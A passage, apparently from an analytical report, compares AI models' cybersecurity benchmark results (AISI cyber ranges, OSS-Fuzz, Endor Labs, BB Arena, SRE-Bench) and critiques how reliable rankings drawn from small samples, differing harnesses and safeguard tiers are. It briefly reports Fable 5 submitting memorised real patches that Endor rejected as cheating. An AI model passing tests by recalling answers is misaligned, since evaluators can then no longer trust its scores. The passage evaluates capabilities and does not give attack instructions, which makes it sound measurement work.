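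Ten runs of each model can reveal only very large differences. If one model completes the range three times, the other must complete it nine times for the p-value to fall below 0.05 (eight gives 0.07). If the true rates were 30% and 20%, AISI would need roughly 290 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison would cost nearly $50,000 at that price.

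That expense would make little sense for AISI's main purpose in April, which was to find out whether any model could complete such an attack, because one success is enough to show that. But the ten runs are a poor basis for deciding which of two similar models is better.

### The two versions of Mythos Preview

After its first report, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in the model's development. The institute published the new results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

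| Range | GPT-5.5 | Newer Mythos Preview | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | p ≈ 0.37 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | p ≈ 0.21 |

No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 also has three completions of The Last Ones here, compared with two in the earlier report. That one extra success would have tied it with the first version of Mythos Preview, so the spring ranking on the range was weak evidence that one model was better.

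The two checkpoints also caused confusion outside AISI's tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some commentators thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 partly because they were relying on results from the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, had received a stronger version on 7 April. A table that labels results only "Mythos Preview" can therefore mix two models of different strength.

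A second reason, according to Epoch AI, is that many of the benchmarks in those early comparisons were close to saturated. AISI's longest narrow tasks were too. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. With attempts capped at only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. Success on the expert level was still around 70%, so the longest tasks were not the hardest, and the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a model.

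AISI's time horizons estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The estimates had doubled every 4.7 months before GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and both models far exceeded that trend. Because both failed almost none of the long tasks, AISI could not tell how far their abilities extended, and the upper ends of both error ranges are very high. A chart of time horizons can therefore show that both models are far ahead of older ones, but not which of the two is ahead.

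### When weak results add up

Neither result is convincing alone (p = 0.37 and p = 0.21). But both favour the newer Mythos Preview, and two equally good models would often each have done better on one of the two ranges.

A combined test can take this into account. Across both ranges, the newer Mythos Preview had nine completions and GPT-5.5 had three. If the models were equally good on each range, chance would produce a total split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 7% of the time. (Like Fisher's test, this calculation keeps the number of completions on each range fixed.) The result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is much stronger evidence than either range provides alone.

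Results from outside the institute also favor Mythos Preview, which beat GPT-5.5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, ranks the April version of Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5 as well. These results make it likely that the version Anthropic released to its partners was better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of work, even though ten runs on The Last Ones could not establish it.

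Adding up results like this is valid only if the reader also counts the unfavourable ones, because almost any model will have a few small leads if there are enough benchmarks to choose from. The results also need to be reasonably independent. AISI's two ranges are similar kinds of test, and if AISI's harness suited Claude models, both results would be biased in the same direction and would count for less than two independent results.

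The results being combined also have to come from the same model. It would be a mistake to add the older checkpoint's three completions to the newer one's six, or to use GPT-5.5's small lead over the older checkpoint on expert tasks to offset the newer checkpoint's lead. The evidence that the newer checkpoint improved on the older one is modest. The older checkpoint also completed The Last Ones three times in ten and never completed Cooling Tower, so if it had ten attempts at each, the combined p-value is again about 0.07.

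### DeepSeek V4-Pro on short tasks and long ones

In July 2026, AISI published a comparison in which the results of the two kinds of test differed more. AISI tested two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and looked for the older closed models that performed most like them.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about level with Claude Opus 4.5 |
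| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles but got less far on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which AISI did not count among the leaders in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 also compared less well on the range than on the puzzles, but its drop was smaller.

The match on narrow tasks is based on 70 tasks, with five attempts at each. Only eight of these were at expert level, so the overall averages mostly reflect easier work. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens, and the closest matches stayed the same. The range comparison uses the average number of steps completed over ten runs. This is more informative than counting completed runs, because a run that stops at step 15 counts for more than one that stops at step 5.

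AISI nevertheless regards the range comparison as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. That is reasonable, but the pattern seems unlikely to be chance, since both open-weight models did relatively worse on the range and AISI found broadly similar results on its other ranges.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill needed for the next step, or it may have been unable to keep a long plan going, and testers can't tell which from the record of steps completed. They could find out more by starting the model just beyond the point where it usually stops. If it then continued without trouble, that one step was probably the obstacle.

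Price could change the order again for a user with a fixed budget. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so a user could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if DeepSeek's failures were partly due to chance, but much less if it stalled at the same step every time.

### Zero Energy

By late 2026 AISI needed a harder range than The Last Ones, whose designers had planted a weak route for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, which has no planted route and tests whether a model can find its own way through a better-protected network. It simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed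 the design, according to TNW's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

AISI took five months to prepare the range and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Two of the first three models to attempt it solved it in every completed run:

| Model | Solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
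| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no solves | no solves |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The five hours in TNW's headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time, about a third of its median.

A few runs are enough to show a difference this large. Even if Sol had made only three attempts and failed them all, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.002 against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes. So the gap between Sol and the Astra models is not due to luck, at least under these conditions. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

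Both Astra models have perfect records, so the completion counts do not show which is better. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still solve the range 12 times out of 12 in about 5% of such tests, so a perfect record does not mean that a model always succeeds. Time and cost are more useful for comparing the two. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed well under half as much time and money as the other model, although the cost depends on OpenAI's prices as well as the model's efficiency.

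Saying that the models "broke into a company network" would also overstate the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold inside the network. The runs therefore show that the Astra models could take over a hardened network from an internal position, but not whether they could have got in from outside. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, so it is also unclear whether the models would have escaped notice.

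If the error affected all three models alike, their order still holds, but all three come from OpenAI. AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test other developers' models later. Until it does, Zero Energy provides no evidence about whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better or worse than Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 or any other rival. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and OpenAI's models were the first to complete Zero Energy. These results don't show that OpenAI overtook Anthropic, because no Anthropic model had attempted Zero Energy.

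Later tests may not settle the ranking, because AISI plans to change the range. The next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, according to Thesis9. If Mythos 5.2 solved that version in eight of 12 runs, its score would look worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12, but the two scores would come from different tests. AISI would have to rerun the Astra models from the same starting points to rank them against Mythos 5.2.

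## Claude models at finding, exploiting and fixing bugs

AISI's puzzles and ranges test several skills at once. In July 2026 Anthropic published results that separate finding a vulnerability from exploiting it. Its new general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5, scored within a point of Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but far below it at exploiting them. At a third skill, patching vulnerabilities, Opus 5 beat Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. So which model ranks higher depends on the skill. This difference between skills is probably real, although the scores exaggerate it.

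### Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz

Anthropic's test is named after OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random input to open-source programs to make them crash. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the test uses about 830 of the service's entry points (the places where it feeds in the input), from 228 projects. The model gets an entry point, with no hint about any flaw, and must find one and exploit it as far as it can. Finding a flaw that crashes the program earns 0.2 points, gaining increasing control over the program's memory earns 0.4 to 0.8, and building a full exploit that takes over the program earns 1.0.

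Anthropic also reported a test on Firefox 147, an outdated version of the browser. The model starts from crashes in 50 categories that an older Claude model had found, and has five attempts per category to build an exploit. Both tests ran with safeguards off.

| Result | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | 80% | 79.4% | 38.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 13 | 4 | 0 |
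| Firefox 147, at least partial progress | 90.0% | 87.2% | 68.8% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 88.4% | 52.4% | 8.8% |

The gap in finding is about five targets out of 830, which is no evidence of a difference. The exploit counts, 13 and 4, are also small. Fisher's exact test would give p ≈ 0.048 if the two models had faced separate sets of targets. A paired comparison could give stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the results for each target.

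Firefox 147 gives much better evidence on exploitation. Among attempts that made some progress, Mythos 5 finished 221 of 225 and Opus 5 finished 131 of 218. The 250 attempts are not independent, though. Choosing a promising crash is part of the task, so many of the successes may rest on the same few bugs.

The OSS-Fuzz results support Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also cites Firefox 147, but the model is given the crashes in that test, so partial progress is an early stage of exploitation and doesn't support the claim.

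The figure for Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz is doubtful. Epoch AI gives a crash rate of 61.5%, citing Anthropic's June report on Mythos 5, but the July report gives 38.5%. The two add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 found nothing. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by 41 points if 38.5% is the correct crash rate, or by 18 if 61.5% is. This doesn't affect the comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

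### How far the exploitation gap extends

The gap is narrower on other tests. Mythos 5 built 132 full exploits on ExploitBench and Opus 5 built 99. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, in eight of ten attempts, which AISI judged comparable to Mythos 5. On Doing Life, a similar AISI range with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 on average.

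The ranges contain weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model can make a lot of progress using these, without building a difficult exploit from a memory bug, which may be why Opus 5 kept up.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company deliberately avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that the improvement came from greater general ability. This would fit the results, because finding a flaw depends heavily on reading code carefully, a skill that ordinary programming work also trains, while building exploits is more specialised.

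But the explanation is hard to test from outside. Anthropic followed the same policy with Opus 4.8, yet full exploits on Firefox 147 still rose from 22 with that model to 131 with Opus 5. Exploitation skill evidently follows general ability, but with a delay. Mythos 5 may also be ahead partly because it is a stronger model overall. A version of Opus 5 with the extra training would separate the two causes, but Anthropic has not published one. The company also has a reason to stress the gap, since weak exploitation makes it easier to justify selling Opus 5 to everyone.

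In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, an update to its stronger model, still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the company's cybersecurity tests, including OSS-Fuzz.

### The shortage of tests for finding bugs

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is private, and in June 2026 there was little else to compare it with. Epoch AI found that the fifteen or so benchmarks in its index mostly measure how well models build exploits. Only one, a Microsoft test in which models write rules for detecting attacks, focuses explicitly on defence. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, and considered Anthropic's test the closest thing to one.

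Without such a benchmark, Epoch AI turned to real-world reports, which are hard to interpret. Just after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned.

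*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, is a possible replacement. It extends CyberGym, whose original task gives the model a description of the flaw. The new benchmark uses 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 projects, and it has two settings. In the patch-only setting, the model receives a proof of concept and a crash log, and must fix the bug. In the end-to-end setting, it receives only the code and must find a bug, trigger it and fix it without breaking the project's own tests.

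| Model | Tasks | Fixes a bug it is shown | Finds a bug | Finds and fixes a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost cap | 920 | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% |

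Finding is clearly the harder part. Once GPT-5.4 had found a bug, it went on to fix it 97% of the time.

The table also shows Opus 4.5 as the best of its group at fixing bugs and the worst at finding them, but much of that contrast comes from a cost limit. Shi and colleagues stopped each run after $10 or 90 minutes, and more than half of Opus 4.5's runs reached the cost limit. Without that limit, it found and fixed a bug in 34.1% of tasks. It must have found one at least that often, which puts it ahead of GPT-5.2-Codex's 30.2%. Opus 4.6 gained even more from removing the limit. The capped scores are a fair measure of what $10 buys, but they are poor evidence that Claude models lack skill at finding bugs.

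CyberGym-E2E fills only part of the gap that Epoch AI described. It is public and large, and it scores discovery separately. The published results left room for improvement, but they stop at GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were already no longer the strongest models in June. Newer models may already score close to the maximum.

The scoring is also lenient, because any crash counts as finding a bug. GPT-5.4's patch stopped the crash that Shi and colleagues intended in only 22.2% of tasks. Scoring models only on the intended crash would leave more room for scores to improve, but it would penalise a model for finding a different, equally real bug. Because the grading relies on crashes, the benchmark covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. It misses flaws such as a forgotten permission check, and it doesn't measure how many false alarms a model raises, which matters a great deal to the people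 who must read its reports.

Shi and colleagues also checked for contamination, since the bugs are historical. GPT-5.2-Codex found and fixed bugs in 21.7% of tasks disclosed before its training data ended and 13.0% of later ones. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.19), but it is large enough that memory may have helped. The two figures were almost equal for Opus 4.5.

### Fable 5 on Endor Labs' coding tasks

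Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with launch charts that emphasised Firefox exploits, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and CyScenarioBench. But a day later, the security company Endor Labs placed the model in the middle of its own table, with scores of 59.8% on function and 19.0% on security (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*).

In Endor's 200 tasks, the model is not told that there is a vulnerability, although Endor calls the tasks vulnerability fixing. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced the academic benchmark they come from. In each task, the model must write the missing code for a feature that a human programmer once wrote insecurely and someone later patched. The only security guidance is a general instruction to follow good practice. The functional score is the share of tasks on which the code passes the project's ordinary tests. For the security score, the code must also pass hidden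 tests that came with the original patch. This is closer to secure programming than to repair, and very different from building exploits.

Endor leaves out tasks whose security tests are unreasonably strict. Its percentages are consistent with 179 remaining tasks, which would mean that Fable 5 wrote 107 working solutions, 34 of them secure.

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed 21 combinations of model and harness before Fable 5 arrived. Fable 5 would have ranked 15th among them on function but fifth on security, so "mid-table" is a harsh summary of its scores. It also had the highest security score of any model run in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, ahead of Opus 4.7 at 16.8% and Opus 4.8 at 14.5%.

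Endor's time limit and its rule against cheating lowered the score. Fifteen runs exceeded the 40-minute limit, more than for any earlier combination. Endor rejected 38 solutions as cheating, 33 of them because the model had apparently memorised the real patch. One matched 34 lines of the original exactly, including an odd comment. A rejected solution counts as a failure, even though the model might have solved the task without remembering the answer. The security score is therefore a cautious estimate of what Fable 5 can do.

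### Harness, safeguards and Endor's interest

A week later the same model came first when Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, reran the tasks with Cursor, another company's harness. Fable 5 scored 72.6% on function and 29% on security. The previous best security score was 24.0%.

On 25 tasks, only the Cursor run produced a secure solution, and the totals imply about seven tasks where only the Claude Code run did. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Timeouts explain some of the difference, but in 13 of the 25 cases Claude Code finished with working code that left the flaw open. Often it added the right check in one place but missed another that needed it.

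The harness is the most likely cause, though the comparison was not fully controlled. Cursor was still adjusting its connection to the new model and ran a mix of two variants, one with extended thinking and one without.

Safeguards are a less likely explanation for the first result. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Compagna found no refusals in the first run and no sign of requests going to Opus 4.8 in the second, though he could not rule out that some did. The tasks look like ordinary programming, so they should rarely trigger the filters. Fable 5 also had a higher security score than Opus 4.8 in both harnesses, though a lower functional score. These differences would be surprising if Opus 4.8 had written most of the answers.

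Endor sells a security harness for AI coding tools and advertises it on the leaderboard page. Low scores help it sell that product, as does the conclusion that the harness matters more than the model. One error in the second article also favours Endor. Compagna writes that about seven in ten working patches leave the vulnerability open, but the percentages correspond to 52 secure solutions out of 130 working ones, so the true share is six in ten. None of this gives Endor an obvious reason to favour one AI developer over another, and within a week it published the result that corrected its first impression.

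### Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5

In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) compared three Claude models in Claude Code. Its results show the clearest reversal in rankings between exploiting bugs and secure programming.

| Model | Security score, memorised solutions rejected | Security score, memorised solutions counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 37.4% | 41.3% |
| Opus 5 | 32.4% | 46.4% |
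| Fable 5 | 19.6% | 31.8% |

Opus 5 is well ahead of Fable 5, although Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, built far more exploits. Memorisation cannot explain the order, because Opus 5 would still lead by 32.4% to 31.8%, or one task, even if Endor counted every memorised solution for Fable 5 and none for Opus 5.

The size of the lead is less certain. Fable 5 reached 29% in Cursor, 3.4 points below Opus 5's result in Claude Code, and Endor has not published a Cursor result for Opus 5. If Fable 5 does unusually badly in Claude Code, the two models could be close. There is strong evidence that Opus 5 compares much better with Fable 5 on secure programming than on exploits, but weaker evidence that it is better than Fable 5 at secure programming.

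Which model comes first depends on whether Endor Labs counts memorised solutions. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 5 points when Endor rejects them and trails by 5.1 points when it counts them. Endor had earlier applied the same rule to Opus 4.8 in Cursor. After finding memorised patches, it cut the model's security score from 24.7%, which would have been the highest, to 20.7%, which put it fourth.

Another reasonable measure is the share of working solutions that are also secure. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) calculated this share as 43.9% for Opus 5, 42.9% for Fable 5.1, 41.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.4% for Fable 5. The top three are nearly equal, so Fable 5.1 leads the main table because more of its code works, not because its working code is more often secure.

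### Fixing a bug that someone has pointed out

Models do much better when they know what to fix. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) showed this with 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of them and exploited 32.5%, while Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Codex CLI led at patching by a single vulnerability (36 to 35), and Claude Code led at exploiting by ten.

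The researchers concluded that both tools were better at defence than at attack. The percentages don't quite establish that, because patching a bug can be much easier or harder than exploiting it. Comparing the tools with the study's three custom agents is more informative. Those agents scored 40% to 67.5% on exploits but only 45% to 60% on patches, so the coding tools had a specific advantage at patching. That advantage may well have come from harnesses designed for editing code.

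Since then, models have become much better at exploitation, and GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench. They had less room to improve at patching known bugs. The newer models on CyberGym-E2E fixed 83% to 87% of the bugs they were shown, about the same as the coding tools in 2025, although on different tasks. Such tests are no longer much use for identifying the best model. Models now differ when they must find the flaw themselves or avoid it without a warning.

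A more recent patching test, CWE-bench, also produces scores that are close together. Google DeepMind lists them beside ExploitGym on the product page for its Gemini 4 models:

| Model | CWE-bench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | 34.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.0% | blank |

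The first four models are within 4 points of each other on patching but spread over 20 points on exploits. Google's table omits the number of CWE-bench tasks, but whole-number scores would fit a set of 100. The standard error of Carbon's score would then be about 4.5 points, and its three-task lead would mean little. Google also chose which tests to show. On version 2 of the benchmark, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon leads again, with 70.7% against 67.1% for Opus 5.5 and 66.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Neon's 70.7% cannot be compared with Carbon's 71.0% because the benchmark version changed.

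The models in Google's table rank in the same order on patching and exploiting, apart from the tie between Argon and Astra. Patching and exploiting are separate skills, but a stronger model tends to be better at both, and a reversal like the one between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is not typical.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra change places between CWE-bench and Endor's test. Fable 5.1 trails by 10 points in the CWE-bench results on Google's page, but leads on Endor's security score, 37.4% to 34.1%. That lead is fragile, because it amounts to only six tasks and Astra ran out of time on 29. The 10-point deficit is harder to dismiss. The order may change because fixing a flaw and writing secure code from scratch favour different models. Safeguards may also have lowered Fable 5.1's CWE-bench score, since a task that openly concerns a vulnerability is more likely to trigger them, but Google's table doesn't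 show whether they were on.

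## GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in opposite orders

OpenAI's September 2026 table has scores for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on three cybersecurity tests, and Sol leads on all three. Two months later, Opus 5 solved almost twice as many tasks as Sol in a test of attacks on web applications, according to BB Arena's independent leaderboard, *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*

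| Test | Sol | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 12.5% |
| BB Arena | 12 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

The two models may change places because Sol worked for much less time than Opus 5, or because the tests measure different skills. Neither cause is proven, but both are more likely than refusals. OpenAI restricts what Sol will do for ordinary customers, but Sol refused in only one of BB Arena's 100 tasks.

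### Sol's lead at reverse engineering

ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether models can write exploits for known memory bugs. If OpenAI used 869 tasks again, Sol's lead on ExploitGym is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead on ExploitBench equals about three and a half of the 41 bugs.

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which matters because companies sell a lot of software without its source code. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 private programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that they would not be in any model's training data. They compiled the programs into 262 versions, many with protections against analysis. Given a compiled version, a model must complete six tasks that require understanding it, such as decoding files in an unknown format. The main score is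 the share of versions on which a model completes all six.

OpenAI's table shows a 43-point gap on this test, but the two scores probably come from different conditions. Spence and colleagues ran some models in their public form and also report internal runs with safeguards disabled and no budget cap. Sol fully solved 31.5% in its public run, so the 55.9% in OpenAI's table presumably comes from an internal one.

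Opus 5's 12.5% looks like a public result. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* gives scores from runs in which every model had the same tools:

| Type of program | Sol, fully solved | Opus 5, fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 66% | 38% |
| File formats | 44% | 6% |
| Malware | 8% | 0% |
| Games | 0% | 0% |
| Firmware (6 versions only) | 83% | 67% |

These percentages fit totals of 80 versions for Sol and 32 for Opus 5, or about 31% and 12%. If that is right, OpenAI compared an unrestricted Sol with a restricted Opus 5, and the gap under equal conditions is about 18 points. Sol's lead still looks solid. Even on games, where neither model fully solved anything, Sol completed an average of 3.5 of the six tasks, compared with 2.3 for Opus 5.

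The headline *Astra Beats Fable 5.1 88% to 12.5% on Exploit Tests* (Vance, 2026) later attributed the 12.5% to a different model, Claude Fable 5.1, whose SRE-Bench cell in OpenAI's table is blank. Spence and colleagues measured 26.9% for Fable 5.1 in a public run. The headline also describes SRE-Bench as an exploit test, but its designers deliberately left out exploit development.

### Opus 5's lead on web applications

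BB Arena has 100 private labs, which are web applications and APIs with security flaws. The model works "black-box", meaning it can use the application but gets no source code or hints. Each lab has four rungs, from the first break to a completed attack chain, and the model must prove all four to solve the lab. Models get a retry, so the score is closer to pass@2 than to pass@1.

Opus 5 solved 22 labs and Sol solved 12. If the two models had faced separate sets of independent labs, the standard error of the gap would be

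√(0.22 × 0.78/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 points.

The gap of 10 points is therefore about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

Both models faced the same labs, however, so a paired test is better, and its result depends on how many labs both of them solved. The p-value is 0.002 if Opus 5 solved all 12 labs that Sol solved, and about 0.12 if it solved none of them. Opus 5's lead is statistically significant if it solved at least seven of the 12, which is likely because strong models tend to solve the same easy tasks. Opus 5 also leads on rungs, by 178 to 129 out of 400. So Opus 5 probably was better than Sol under BB Arena's conditions, although the evidence is weaker than for Sol's lead on ExploitGym.

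Opus 5's first place is much less certain. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each solved 21 labs, only one fewer than Opus 5, and that difference does not show that Opus 5 is better than either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved the most labs on the first attempt, with 17, so Opus 5 ranks first only when the retry is counted.

### Possible causes of the reversal

The two sources differ in almost every respect that could matter:

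| | OpenAI's table | BB Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | exploiting memory bugs, reverse engineering | attacking web applications |
| Source code | provided on ExploitGym, withheld on SRE-Bench | withheld |
| Effort setting | best score from any setting | High for both models |
| Harness | OpenAI's own set-up for Sol | one neutral harness for all models |
| Safeguards | off for Sol's exploit tests | refusals counted |
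| Evaluator | OpenAI, which makes Sol | outside evaluator |

Sol had one refusal and Opus 5 had none. Even if Sol had solved the refused lab, it would have trailed Opus 5 by 22 to 13. Refusals did change the overall leaderboard, because BB Arena doesn't rank a configuration (a model at one effort setting) if refusals stopped it in more than 10 labs, and this rule removed 11 of the 31 configurations. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are not in the ranking, so Opus 5's first place is not evidence that it beats them.

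A count of refusals can miss other effects of safeguards, such as if a provider passes a request to a weaker model or a model reduces its effort without any notice. BB Arena has a label for "verified cyber access", which suggests that some models ran with relaxed safeguards, but its ranking table doesn't show which. Safeguards could have affected the gap in ways other than refusals, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

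Sol spent an average of 10.3 minutes and 2.4 million tokens per lab, compared with 24.3 minutes and 7.1 million tokens for Opus 5. Fourteen of the 20 ranked models averaged between 23 and 26 minutes, which suggests they were hitting a time limit. Sol usually stopped well before that. A higher effort setting might have kept it working, and OpenAI's table uses whichever setting gave the best score. But longer runs don't guarantee more solves. Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 24.6 minutes and also solved 12 labs. BB Arena could test this explanation by running Sol at its highest setting.

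Using one harness for every model removes one difference, but that harness may still suit some models better than others. These two models have changed places for a similar reason on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can solve problems in unfamiliar environments. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol moved ahead when OpenAI used its latest programming interface and two additional settings. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair. We can only guess whether they would help Sol on BB Arena.

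OpenAI had an interest in Sol's scores and removed the ExploitGym time limit for its own models. That can't explain the whole reversal, because Sol also leads in Vals AI's SRE-Bench results. Vals AI and BB Arena are both outside evaluators, and each gave all models the same tools, yet their results put Sol and Opus 5 in opposite orders. BB Arena sells labs for training AI models, so it benefits if its labs look difficult, but this gives it no obvious reason to favour Opus 5.

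**Skill.** The lack of source code is a poor explanation by itself, since SRE-Bench withholds it too and Sol leads there. The type of flaw is a more promising explanation. Web flaws are often mistakes in an application's logic, such as letting one customer see another's invoices, and finding them doesn't require the specialised work of exploiting a memory bug. This would fit Opus 5's earlier results, which were strong on AISI's simulated networks and weaker on building exploits. A proper test would run both models on web flaws and memory bugs with the same harness, effort setting and time limit.

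### One model, several access tiers

Refusals contribute little to this reversal, but they can greatly affect what a customer gets. AI companies now sell the same underlying model in several access tiers, with stricter safeguards for the public than for approved security teams.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model. Anthropic attributes any gap between their scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a scientific research benchmark the gap is small, with Fable at 74.6% and Mythos at 75.3%. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's table lists only the Mythos scores, which are clearly labelled.

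OpenAI's September table is easier to misread because the ExploitGym scores listed under Fable's name come from Mythos. Those scores are a reasonable guide to the underlying models, but a customer who chose Fable because of them would get a product with safeguards designed to block or limit this kind of work.

OpenAI has tiers as well. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports how often three versions of GPT-5.6 answered requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing:

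| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Sol, standard version | 1.5% |
| Sol for vetted defenders, without system-level guardrails | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, for more advanced security work | 95% |

Removing the guardrails around Sol made almost no difference, so most of the refusals probably come from Sol's own training. "Without safeguards" can therefore mean either a model without outside filters or a version that also refuses less. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, received both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one for its tests.

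OpenAI and BB Arena used different requests, which may explain why the 1.5% also seems to conflict with Sol's single refusal on BB Arena. OpenAI's requests included building exploit chains and bypassing logins, while BB Arena's instructions may have sounded less alarming. Sol may also have had relaxed safeguards on BB Arena. A refusal rate from one set of prompts can't predict how a model will behave on another test.

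GPT-6 Astra had an especially wide gap between what it could do and what customers could use it for. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym without production safeguards, but OpenAI said the version it launched would refuse to create even proof-of-concept exploits. Customers could use it to review and patch code. For an ordinary user, the launched version might therefore have scored close to zero on ExploitGym.

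### Which score to use

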